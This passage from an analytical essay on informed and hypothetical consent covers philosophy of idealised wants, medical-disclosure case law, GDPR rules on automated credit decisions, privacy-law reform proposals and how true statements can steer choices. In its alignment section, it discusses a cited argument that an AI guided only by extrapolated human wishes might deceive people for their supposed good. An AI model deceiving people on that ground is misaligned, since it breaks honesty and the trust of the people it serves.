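If the loan applicant's good is whatever her fully informed self would want for herself, then she gains nothing from reading the lender's explanation, because her informed self already knows what is in it. This is a case of what the philosopher Robert Shope in 1978 named the conditional fallacy, the mistake of defining something by what would happen under a condition that itself changes that thing.

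The fallacy is a more serious problem for the strong definition of consent. A patient agrees to a biopsy to find out whether a lump is cancerous. If the lump is benign, her fully informed self would know this and refuse the biopsy. Read literally, the definition implies that she has not consented to the biopsy, and that people whose houses never burn down did not consent to paying for fire insurance.

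Railton tries to avoid the fallacy by treating A+, the informed version of a person A, as an adviser. On his account, quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), we ask A+ "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's actual situation, rather than what A+ wants for himself. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't realise it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even if he were not thirsty himself.

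This answers the point about reading the explanation, since an adviser can want an ignorant person to learn more. It also helps with a case that Enoch takes from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. You shouldn't borrow an absent colleague's book without asking if he would resent it, even though he would gladly lend it if you asked. Enoch suggests asking what an ideal adviser would recommend for the colleague as he actually is, and the adviser can take the resentment into account. A user may likewise resent an AI agent that buys something without asking, even if she would have approved the purchase.

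It doesn't help with the biopsy, because an adviser who knows that the lump is harmless may still advise the patient to skip the needle. Hindsight causes the problem, and the obvious remedy is Brandt's restriction to information available at the time. Loeb objects that this would make a person's good depend implausibly on the science of the day. This seems right about well-being, because radium was no better for people in 1900 than it is now. But for consent the restriction is an advantage, because it explains why Dougherty's patient could consent to a radium enema in 1900.

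The adviser is also limited in what it can ask for. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the adviser, my informed self, cannot want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me. Whether a desire would be rational for me depends on how I could come to have it, so what the adviser can reasonably want for me depends on what it could reliably convey to me, given my actual abilities. The adviser then has much the same problem as a doctor trying to explain something difficult to a confused patient.

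Even good advice may lack authority over the person who gets it. Rosati argues that learning everything could change someone so much that her actual self would have no reason to defer to the person she would become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports her further complaint that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations, which may conflict with her ideals about the kind of person to be. He replies that those ideals can count among her motivations. This may give her an adviser who shares her ideals, but people are free to reject even excellent advice from such an adviser. If Lonnie insists on the milk, Lonnie-Plus's disapproval doesn't give anyone permission to take it away.

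### Whether there is a good reason to idealise

*Ideal Decisions* asks a version of a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Is something in my interests because my idealised self would choose it, or would that self choose it because it is in my interests?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch compares asking what people would want with better information to checking a watch's battery. We check the battery because we want the watch's reading to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading determined the time, checking the battery would be pointless. Similarly, it makes sense to consider better-informed wants if wants are evidence of something independent, such as what is really good for people. But Brandt and Railton hold that a person's good depends on her wants. Enoch therefore objects that they cannot use this natural reason for idealising wants, and that without it they are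 just avoiding counterexamples.

Sobel replies with a reason that doesn't assume any independent good. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, though she would love it if she tried it. She is indifferent to pineapple as she imagines it. Information gives her a more accurate idea of pineapple, so that she reacts to what it is actually like. This seems a good answer for pineapple, and it carries over to the loan. The applicant said yes to the processing as she pictured it, without the pharmacy payments, and we want to know how she would react to the processing the lender actually does.

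It is a weaker reason for replacing her answer with the informed one. The general test in Enoch's later article on hypothetical consent is that a reason for idealising must fit the reasons for caring about the actual response. If we ask for people's consent only to protect them from harm, their informed answer might protect them better than their actual one. But if we ask because the decision is theirs, replacing their answer defeats the purpose of asking.

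### Whether a hypothetical yes has moral force

Ronald Dworkin made the best-known argument that hypothetical consent is not binding. John Rawls had argued that principles of justice are those people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. In *The Original Position* (1975), Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday because I didn't know its value, but on Tuesday I discover that it is valuable. You cannot make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that I would have agreed on Monday.

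Hypothetical agreement is not consent even when it is informed, so a defender of informed acceptance cannot dismiss this example by saying that the owner would have agreed only out of ignorance. Suppose instead that the painting is worthless, I wrongly think it is a masterpiece, and I would gladly sell it for $100 if I knew the truth. More information makes this hypothetical sale fairer, but you still may not take the painting and leave the money, because I have not agreed to sell it.

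According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Kant associated respect for persons with treating them only in ways they could possibly or rationally consent to, not with their actual consent. Enoch gives a more limited defence of hypothetical consent. He argues that what someone would have said can matter without having all the effects of actual consent. For example, it might make an act less wrong without making it permissible.

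In one of his cases, a man who doesn't share your language is about to cross an unstable bridge. An interpreter will take time to arrive, so you hold the man back, although he struggles. It seems relevant that he would have changed his plans if he had known the bridge was unstable. His case looks similar to that of the misinformed patient whom doctors may not restrain and operate on. One difference is that the man can still cross once the interpreter has explained the danger, whereas the patient cannot undo the operation.

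Enoch's most useful examples show that correctly predicting a patient's choice may not determine whether doctors should follow it. Two unconscious patients need a blood transfusion, and both would refuse it if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist, and the other is merely terrified of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may transfuse the patient who fears needles, but is not sure about the Christian Scientist. The patient who fears needles may see his fear as an affliction and wish it didn't sway him. The Christian Scientist wants to have her commitment and to act on it, so doctors who override it go against something central to who she is.

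He then imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist who is just as devout but would have given in and asked for the blood, against his deepest commitment. Enoch admits that he doesn't know what to say about this patient. His uncertainty is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer consent from predicted behaviour, because a model that correctly predicted all three patients' answers would group the needle-phobic patient with the steadfast believer, and the weak-willed believer with people who have no objection.

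As with the father's salt, a person's actual refusal still stands when the decision is theirs. Enoch says that no ending to the sentence "she said 'no,' but she would have consented had" would make sex permissible. He does allow some gentle idealising even of a person's own decisions. Correcting an apparent slip in a composer's score may respect her decision, but if she is there insisting that the note is right, we can no longer claim to be doing what she decided. Similarly, a travel agent program could reasonably treat "31 June" as a slip, provided it drops the correction if the user objects.

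### Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

The case for hypothetical consent is strongest for patients who cannot decide and have left no instructions. Doctors commonly ask relatives what the patient would have wanted, but a 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found that surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only 68% of the time. Annette Rid and Wendler have proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that would estimate a patient's choice from the preferences of people with similar characteristics.

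One objection concerns the kind of evidence such a program would use. If 80% of men of a patient's age and religion would refuse a ventilator, the program might predict that he would refuse it too, although the prediction is not based on his own thinking. Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) compares this with a court that finds someone liable purely because most people in that person's position did what the person is accused of. He concludes that anyone troubled by such evidence in court should also be troubled by its use in predicting a patient's choices.

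The comparison is not exact, because a court can acquit when the evidence is of the wrong kind, but doctors must either give a patient who needs a ventilator one or withhold it. Other critics say that the program would rely on evidence the patient would never have considered, and so fail to respect his autonomy. EJ Jardas, David Wasserman and Wendler reviewed these criticisms in 2022 and concluded that they give no reason to reject a predictor. If the aim is to give the patient the treatment he would have chosen, a more accurate method serves it better. The stronger version of the criticism is that his reasons matter as well as his choice. Enoch's needle phobia case supports this version, since acting on a bare prediction of "no" would deny that patient a transfusion he probably should have.

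Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) address part of this with a personalised predictor, a language model trained on the patient's own writings and past decisions. Its accuracy would need to be tested by experiment. Like the model that predicted data-sharing choices, it would reproduce the gaps in his knowledge, and he may have known nothing about ventilators. It would also only predict that he would have said yes, when he never actually did. A person could avoid part of this problem by agreeing in advance to let such a model guide his care.

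The same technology is more troubling when it is used on patients who are awake and entitled to decide for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that such patients will refuse treatments that highly reliable algorithms predict they would later be glad to have had. Later gladness is a poor stand-in for consent. Enoch points out that a Christian Scientist might be perfectly happy afterwards about a transfusion she had refused, but the objection to giving it would remain. The treatment itself may sometimes produce the gladness, as a brain implant could, and then the prediction is weak evidence of what the patient would have accepted beforehand.

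### Extrapolating everyone at once

Some AI researchers have considered idealised wants as a goal for AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) lists ideal preferences as one possible target for alignment, alongside instructions, intentions, interests and values. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which a powerful AI would do what humanity would collectively want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. The AI would act where those wishes agree.

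The objections about representation and order apply here too, since different ways of informing billions of people might lead them to agree on different things. A collective wish also cannot replace an individual's consent. Even if humanity, once informed, wanted the loan applicant to share her bank records, she would not have given the lender permission to read them.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, also prefer idealised wants to actual ones, but they object that Yudkowsky makes wanting the only test of what is right. An AI using that test would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity would endorse some kindly deception. They propose making honesty a fixed constraint that no prediction about what people would want could override. They don't show that idealised humanity would endorse deception, but their point also applies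 to individuals. A lender whose model predicts that the applicant would accept if fully informed could cite that prediction as a reason not to tell her about the pharmacy payments.

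## How do courts and regulators decide whether consent was informed?

Judges cannot leave open how much information is enough, because a patient who sues must either win or lose. In medical cases they make the question manageable by asking two narrower ones. They ask whether the fact the doctor left out was material, meaning significant enough that the doctor should have disclosed it. They also ask about causation, which usually means asking whether the patient would have refused the treatment if told that fact.

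The answers don't quite settle whether the patient consented. In *Scott v. Bradford* (1979), the Oklahoma Supreme Court explained that a doctor who treats someone without any consent commits battery, whereas a doctor who obtains consent without explaining the risks may be liable for negligence. Negligence requires an injury, so if a surgeon hides a risk of paralysis and the operation goes well, the patient has no negligence claim. On Dougherty's account, however, the surgeon may have operated without valid consent.

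### Which facts are material

In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, who was nineteen, had spinal surgery for back pain. His mother had asked the surgeon, William Spence, whether the operation was serious, and he said it was no more serious than any other operation. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), Spence testified that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis even without a fall. He thought telling patients this was bad practice because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

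Before *Canterbury v Spence*, most American courts that had considered the matter measured disclosure by what doctors customarily told their patients. The judges in *Canterbury* rejected this standard because it let the medical profession decide how much patients may know. They also declined to require "full" disclosure, since no doctor can discuss every remote risk. They held instead that a risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person deciding about the treatment in what the doctor knows, or should know, to be the patient's position. The test covers a "cluster of risks" as well as a single one. Several small risks may together put off a patient who would have accepted any one of them alone.

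The judges admitted that the best rule for patients would require doctors to disclose whatever the individual patient considered significant. They rejected it because doctors cannot know what each patient is thinking, and negligence depends on what a person could have foreseen. On this approach, Candace would not be at fault for failing to tell Courtney that the skis in her basement had belonged to Stalin.

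British law takes more account of the individual patient. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, was expecting a large baby, and there was a 9–10% risk that its shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth, which is an emergency for mother and child. Her obstetrician did not mention the risk, and the baby was gravely injured. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor is or should be aware that this particular patient would. The court took the second part of this test from an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye and had anxiously asked about risks. A small risk to her other eye mattered far more to her than it would to most people.

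The judges added that a percentage alone cannot determine whether a risk is material, because materiality also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life and what alternatives she has. A doctor does not satisfy the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by collecting a signature. A doctor also may not withhold a risk to stop a patient from making what the doctor considers a bad choice, as Montgomery's obstetrician had done. Her policy was not to mention the risk, because most diabetic women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean.

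If lenders had the same duty, the second part of the test would be demanding for a company that holds a year of an applicant's bank transactions, because a proposer that knows more about a person has less excuse for not knowing what matters to her. For example, if the lender's software can infer from her pharmacy payments that she is ill, the lender has good reason to expect that she would care about the inference.

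Doctors must also tell patients about reasonable alternatives, but the UK Supreme Court has given the medical profession back much of the power to decide which alternatives are reasonable. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist did not offer a 39-year-old man anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of the heart condition they might have treated. He died of a cardiac arrest days later. His family argued that she should have told him about the drugs and that he would have taken them. The court held that a doctor need not mention a treatment she considers unreasonable for the patient if a responsible body of medical opinion supports her view.

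The judges gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments. If the doctor decides that four are reasonable, and responsible colleagues would support that decision, she has to discuss only those four. The judges reasoned that requiring more would make doctors describe treatments they thought inappropriate and give patients too much information. This rule is sensible for a doctor whose colleagues can assess her judgement. But she need not mention a fifth option that other responsible doctors would offer, even if the patient might have refused the recommended treatment had he known about it. The rule would be much harder to defend for a lender, which could decide that a competitor's cheaper loan was not a reasonable alternative.

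### Would the patient have refused?

A fact can be material without being decisive. Someone may think hard about a 1% risk of paralysis and have the operation anyway. Courts therefore have to find out what a patient would have done if he had been told about the risk, and the obvious method is to ask him.

The *Canterbury* judges thought it a poor method to ask the patient whether he would have declined the treatment had he known the risk, because by the time of the trial he has already suffered the harm he was not told about. His answer is a guess, perhaps influenced by the injury, and a jury can do little except decide whether he seems believable. The judges therefore adopted an objective test, under which the patient proves causation if a prudent person in his position, suitably informed, would have declined the treatment. His own testimony is relevant but not decisive.

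Seven years later, the Oklahoma judges chose a subjective test in *Scott v. Bradford*. Norma Jo Scott's hysterectomy left her with urine leaking from her bladder, which took three more operations to correct. She said she would have refused the hysterectomy if her surgeon had explained the risks. Five of the nine judges held that the jury in such cases must decide whether the patient herself would have refused, even if unreasonably. They objected that under *Canterbury*, a patient who would have refused loses her right to decide whenever a reasonable person would have consented. The other four preferred the *Canterbury* test. The new rule applied only to later cases, so the court left the jury's verdict against Scott in place.

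The majority answered the worry about hindsight by saying that a careful doctor can always protect himself if he informs his patients. This gives doctors a good reason to disclose, but it does not make a patient's testimony more accurate when a doctor has failed to do so.

Suppose the same undisclosed risk injures 100 patients, 30 of whom would have refused the operation had they known about it. Under the objective test, a court may well conclude that a prudent person would have gone ahead. All 100 would then lose, including the 30, so the test fails patients with unusual values. Under the subjective test, all 100 may sincerely testify, with hindsight, that they would have refused. If juries believe them, doctors must compensate 70 people who would have had the operation anyway. This test also favors patients who are good at appearing sincere.

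Most US states use the objective test, according to a Rutgers teaching note that raises the question of whether the test is consistent with individual autonomy. *Revitalizing Informed Consent and Protecting Patient Autonomy* (Tenenbaum, 2012) calls for abandoning it. The criticism matters in cases like Enoch's example of an unconscious Christian Scientist. If a prudent person would accept a blood transfusion, the test protects her only if her faith counts as part of her "position".

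Canadian judges have tried a middle way. In a passage from *Reibl v Hughes* quoted by Alexi, a legal research service, the Supreme Court of Canada imagines a reasonable person in the patient's particular position, which here included his expectation of a full pension. This is fairer to the patient, but the test becomes less objective with each circumstance that judges add, and if they add all of the patient's beliefs and fears, the imagined person is no different from the patient.

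In New South Wales, the *Civil Liability Act 2002* instead requires the court to determine what the injured person would actually have done, in light of all the circumstances. Her statements after the injury about what she would have done are inadmissible unless they go against her own interest, so the court has to rely on other evidence, such as the questions she asked beforehand or the risks she had taken in the past. This seems better than replacing her with an imaginary person, because it excludes the evidence most affected by hindsight but still considers what she herself would have done. However, a patient who told nobody about her fears may have no way to prove them.

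*Montgomery* shows that the outcome also depends heavily on which risk the court imagines the doctor disclosing. The trial judge asked what Montgomery would have done if she had known about the very small risk of grave injury to her baby. He did not find her evidence reliable and decided that she would still have chosen a vaginal birth. The Supreme Court held that he should have asked about the 9–10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck, and should have imagined a discussion in which nobody pressed her to accept the doctor's recommendation. The obstetrician, who was on the other side, had given excellent evidence on that question when she testified that Montgomery would no doubt have requested a caesarean if told of the risk.

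The person who withheld the fact had therefore supplied the best evidence that it would have changed the decision. A lender might unintentionally create similar evidence in an internal email that recommends removing a line about pharmacy payments because too many applicants close the page when they see it. With that email, nobody would need to rely on an applicant's memory to show that the line mattered.

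### Consent to automated decisions

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what the lender may do with personal data. Consent is one of several legal grounds for using such data, and it must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Clicks to Consensus* that these conditions require a voluntary choice, separate choices for separate uses, clear information and an affirmative act. Ticking a box can count as an affirmative act, but staying silent does not. The lender must also be able to prove that the applicant consented.

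Unlike a court hearing a medical negligence case, a regulator applying the GDPR's definition does not need to ask what the applicant would have done with better information. If the lender never told her what it would use her data for, her consent is invalid even if she would have ticked the box anyway, so the regulator avoids the problem of hindsight. Unlike Dougherty, the regulator also treats two applicants who saw the same inadequate screen alike, even if the omission changed only one of their answers. This approach is less precise about individuals, but a regulator can apply it to many applicants at once.

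Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless an exception applies. According to the National Law Review, the exceptions include the person's explicit consent and cases where the decision is necessary for a contract. Legislation can also authorise such decisions. An applicant who has explicitly consented can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

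In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it made no decisions because it only calculated the probability that someone would repay, and banks decided whether to lend. As the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

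If a lender relies heavily on a score from an agency, the agency needs an exception of its own. Ticking a box on the lender's screen may not count as consent to a decision by a company the applicant has never heard of. If the agency relies on her explicit consent, someone has to tell her enough about the scoring to make that consent informed.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU clarified how much a company must disclose about an automated decision. An Austrian operator had refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's software rated her credit as insufficient. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. According to the passage of the CJEU's ruling quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the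 company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

A general description of credit scoring would not satisfy this requirement. If the lender's software raised the applicant's interest rate because of her pharmacy payments, an explanation that mentioned only her "transaction history" would hardly let her challenge the decision. If the lender claims that its method is a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests, according to *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (MLex, 2025).

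The ruling concerned the right of access, which lets people ask a company about data it already holds. An explanation given after the decision can help the applicant contest it, but it cannot make her earlier consent informed. The GDPR also requires companies to provide meaningful information about such decisions when they collect the data. But a company can meet this duty without anyone checking that the applicant understood, whereas the *Montgomery* judges said the doctor's discussion aims to ensure that the patient understands.

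### Changes to the law in the EU and UK

Article 22 may yet change under the Digital Omnibus, a European Commission proposal intended to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted this. The Council's presidency circulated a *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the changes to Article 22's structure appeared to have been removed.

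The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Summaries of that position in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* list no change to Article 22, which suggests the Council still wants to leave the article unchanged. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before the two can negotiate a final text. Until they do, the existing Article 22 remains law.

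Other parts of the Council's text would reduce the need for consent. Websites would need it for fewer kinds of cookies, and a new article would make it easier to process personal data for AI without it. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relies on the campaign group noyb, reports that companies would be presumed to have a "legitimate interest" in such processing. The activist Max Schrems calls this a "digital expropriation". Lewis Silkin describes the same part of the package more mildly, as clarifying the legal basis for using personal data to develop AI. Both descriptions imply that companies would ask for consent less often, but not that they would explain more when they ask.

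In 2025, the UK Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which replaces Article 22, on automated decisions, in the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU. Under the new rules, companies can generally let software make significant decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions. They must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, still generally require explicit consent or a narrow public-interest justification.

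If the lender's software uses only the loan applicant's salary and rent, the UK reform makes her consent to an automated decision largely unnecessary. If it infers an illness from her pharmacy payments, the inference arguably counts as health data, and the lender may need her explicit consent. A lender that wants to avoid asking for consent therefore has a reason to claim that its software infers nothing about health.

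### Repairing or replacing consent

In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) describe a loss of faith in consent across American law, from sexual relations to criminal punishment, and suggest that reforming consent rules alone will typically fail to protect vulnerable people. In privacy law, the dispute is over whether to weaken consent, demand more of it, abolish it or make it collective.

Solove (2024) argues in *Murky Consent* that consent to data processing is mostly a fiction in both Europe and the United States, and that it should have less legal force. American companies that rely on notice and choice often treat people who don't opt out as having agreed. A 1999 American law requires financial institutions to send privacy notices and let customers opt out of some data sharing. The Federal Trade Commission acts against companies that break the promises in their notices, but a lender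 can keep those promises even if no customer has read them.

Solove thinks clearer notices cannot solve the problem. Short notices leave out what matters, people don't read long ones, and even experts cannot fully understand what algorithms will do with personal data. He considers the European requirement of an active yes an improvement, but it leads thousands of organisations to ask for consent, and companies can still get a yes through pressure or manipulative design. He does not want to abolish consent, because some people do want to trade their data for a discount and should be free to do so.

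He proposes that the law treat most consent to data processing as "murky", somewhere between a yes and a no. Murky consent would give a company only a weak and restricted permission, which regulators could cancel. The company would have to obtain consent appropriately, avoid thwarting people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid unreasonable risks. A lender that raised the applicant's interest rate because of her pharmacy payments would probably violate her reasonable expectations, regardless of the small print.

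This would protect her without anyone having to find out what she knew or would have done. But someone still has to decide which expectations are reasonable, so the proposal has some of the weakness of the objective test in *Canterbury*. It would do little for an applicant who objects to something most people expect.

Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, think the law should stop tolerating the fiction that people understand what they consent to. They propose a standard of "demonstrably informed consent", under which whoever designs the request would have to produce reliable evidence that the person understands the consequential terms. They point out that companies already test employees' comprehension in online ethics training, and report preliminary experiments suggesting that similar checks are feasible for consent.

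Of these proposals, this one is closest to informed acceptance. It also has an advantage over the medical cases, because the company gathers the evidence when the person says yes, before anyone has suffered harm or has a reason to misremember. Its main difficulty is defining "consequential". If the lender chooses which terms to test, it can ask the applicant three questions about repayments and none about pharmacy payments. She could answer all three correctly and still not know the fact that would have made her refuse. Courts or regulators would have to decide which terms are consequential, using something like the test of materiality.

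Requiring a comprehension test also means deciding what happens to people who fail it. In the biobank study, many of the experts were unwilling to turn people away for missing a fact that the panel had called essential. A strict test for loans might exclude people who need to borrow and who would accept the terms if they understood them. A test would also be too burdensome to require for every cookie. Frischmann and Rajtmajer identify five contexts in which the case for their standard is strong, and limiting it to contexts like these seems more promising than a general rule.

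Bougiakiotis (2026) argues in *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law* that the decision to share data also concerns people other than the person who shares it. When a thousand customers let a lender read their transactions, the lender may learn that a pattern of pharmacy payments predicts missed repayments. It can then use that pattern to assess other people, who had no say in what those customers shared. Bougiakiotis says that imposing such burdens on others without considering their interests is morally unjustifiable, and that consent therefore cannot justify it. Informing the customers better would not answer this objection.

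He also treats privacy as a public good, like clean air. Even perfectly rational and informed people would share too much, because each gets the discount while everyone bears the loss of privacy. He concludes that the law should abolish consent as a basis for using data but keep people's other rights over their data.

The argument is strong where data about one person reveals something about others, but weaker where the consequences fall mainly on the person who agrees, as when the applicant lets a lender verify her salary. Abolishing consent would also leave legislators or regulators to decide which uses of data to allow. Solove worries that this would involve extensive government control and restrict people's autonomy.

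Kyi and colleagues propose that groups, rather than individuals, decide whether to consent. A "consent assembly" of randomly selected people who resemble the affected population would hear from the different parties, discuss the proposed use of data, and decide whether to consent and on what conditions. Governments have used similar assemblies, as Ireland did on same-sex marriage and abortion. An assembly could spend days on a decision that an individual makes in a few seconds, and it could consider effects on people whom no company would ask. The proposal is speculative, and Kyi and colleagues present it as a design for future research.

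An assembly's consent cannot replace the applicant's own, just as the collective wish in Yudkowsky's proposal cannot. It could at most justify a law that limits her rights over her bank records. An assembly might be more useful for deciding what lenders must disclose. In *Canterbury*, the judges left it to a jury to decide, years after the operation, whether a 1% risk of paralysis was material. An assembly could consider the same kind of question about pharmacy payments before lenders ask for consent, and each applicant would still decide whether to give it.

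## How can true statements be used to obtain a yes?

Disclosure rules mainly specify which facts a proposer must include. A proposer can follow these rules and still influence the answer, without lying or changing what people want, because it also decides what to find out, how to word it, how much else to say and how hard it is to refuse.

### Deciding what the customer can learn

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who can choose what to investigate but must report the results honestly. They prove that this choice can win twice as many convictions as full disclosure would, even if the judge is perfectly rational and knows what the prosecutor is doing. The same arithmetic applies to a seller who chooses what to test and reports the results honestly to a buyer.

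Suppose a lender sells insurance that repays the loan if the borrower falls ill. The policy's exclusions make it a good fit for only 30 of every 100 borrowers. No borrower knows whether she is one of the 30, and each will buy only if she thinks the chance of a good fit is at least 50%. If the lender tells borrowers nothing, nobody buys. If it checks each borrower's circumstances and tells her the result, 30 buy and 70 refuse.

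The lender can sell more policies by using a cruder check. It reports "suitable" for every good fit and also for 3/7 of the bad fits, picked at random. Since 3/7 of 70 is 30, 60 borrowers hear "suitable", and half of them are good fits:

P(good fit | "suitable") = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A 50% chance is just enough, so all 60 buy. The other 40 learn that the policy is wrong for them. Sales have doubled from 30 to 60, and half of the buyers would refuse if they were fully informed.

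The lender cannot get more than 60% of borrowers to buy if they reason correctly. The report may raise or lower a borrower's estimate, but the average across all borrowers must remain 30%. If a share *q* of them buy, each with an estimate of at least 50%, they contribute at least 0.5*q* to that average. So 0.5*q* cannot exceed 0.3, and *q* cannot exceed 60%. If borrowers required an estimate of at least 75%, the limit would be 40%.

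On average, the report leaves the borrowers no better off than if the lender had told them nothing. Someone willing to buy when the chance of a good fit is exactly 50% must stand to gain as much from a good fit as she would lose from a bad one, so the losses of 30 buyers cancel the gains of the other 30.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The borrower knows the reporting rule and the 30% figure, and she applies the laws of probability correctly. The lender commits to its rule in advance and cannot alter or hide a result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same even if the lender may withhold results, provided that the borrower can verify whatever it tells her.

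Under these assumptions "suitable" is not a lie, because the borrower knows it means a 50% chance. If she doesn't know the rule and takes the word at face value, the same report misleads her, and the lender could sell to all 100 borrowers by calling everyone suitable. The lender can therefore persuade at most 60% of borrowers who reason carefully, but ordinary customers may be easier to persuade. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the reason.

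Some businesses come close to meeting the assumptions. A software company that offers a limited free trial decides in advance what customers can learn from it. A car salesman may tell some buyers that a car is wrong for them, which makes the other buyers more willing to believe him. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a proposer may reveal less, rather than more, when its interests are closer to the customer's, because less information is then enough to persuade the customer.

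The 30 badly matched buyers may still have consented. Each knew she was taking an even chance, much as a patient who agrees to a biopsy knows it may turn out to have been unnecessary. But here the lender created the uncertainty. The borrower's consent seems valid if a more accurate check would have cost too much. If the lender instead chose the cruder check because it sells more policies, its ignorance is deliberate, which Millum and Bromwich count as a form of control over someone else's decision. A second source of information would also be valuable to a borrower at exactly 50%, because almost any further bad news would change her mind.

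### Wording, grouping and order

Full information would protect every borrower in this example. It does not protect people from the effects of wording.

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some participants read that out of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and recovery, 68 are alive after a year and 34 are alive after five years. For radiation, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Other participants read the same statistics as deaths, with 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation.

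Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18% of the 247 people given survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 given death figures. They argue this happened because cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems a bigger gain than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced doctors or business students with statistical training than among patients, so a comprehension test would probably not have prevented it.

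Neither version left anything out, so a court would find no undisclosed material fact. Yet the wording changed the choice of roughly one person in four. Because each participant saw only one version, we can't tell who these people were. Velleman's objection about different ways of presenting the same facts applies to them, and informed acceptance doesn't determine what they would choose.

Showing people both positive and negative wording stops a proposer from using only the version that works best, but mixed wording is not a neutral midpoint. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, participants who saw both survival and mortality figures leaned towards surgery, as did those who saw only the survival figures. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes a similar result for a treatment that was more effective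 but also more toxic. People found it less desirable after reading only negative wording than after reading positive or mixed wording.

*On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* rejects the assumption that rational people must always respond the same way to logically equivalent statements. This seems right when the choice of words conveys information. A patient whose doctor mentions only the chance of surviving surgery may reasonably infer that the doctor favours it. But this does little to excuse a lender that tests several wordings and keeps the one that gets the most acceptances, because its customers would be seeing a recommendation in words the lender chose to increase sales.

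A proposer can also influence people by splitting one decision into two. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which 150 people made two choices. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. In all, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which is better whatever happens because it gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When people see the combined figures, they always choose the better pair. The combined version is plainly the better guide to what people really want, whereas in the cancer experiment it was unclear which wording was.

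The GDPR's requirement of separate choices for separate uses of data does not ensure that people understand the combined effect of those uses. A loan applicant might tick one box that lets software read her transactions and another that lets the lender adjust her interest rate to her circumstances. She might not notice that together they allow her pharmacy payments to raise her rate. Separate boxes are still useful because they let her accept one use and refuse another, but she also needs to see their combined effect.

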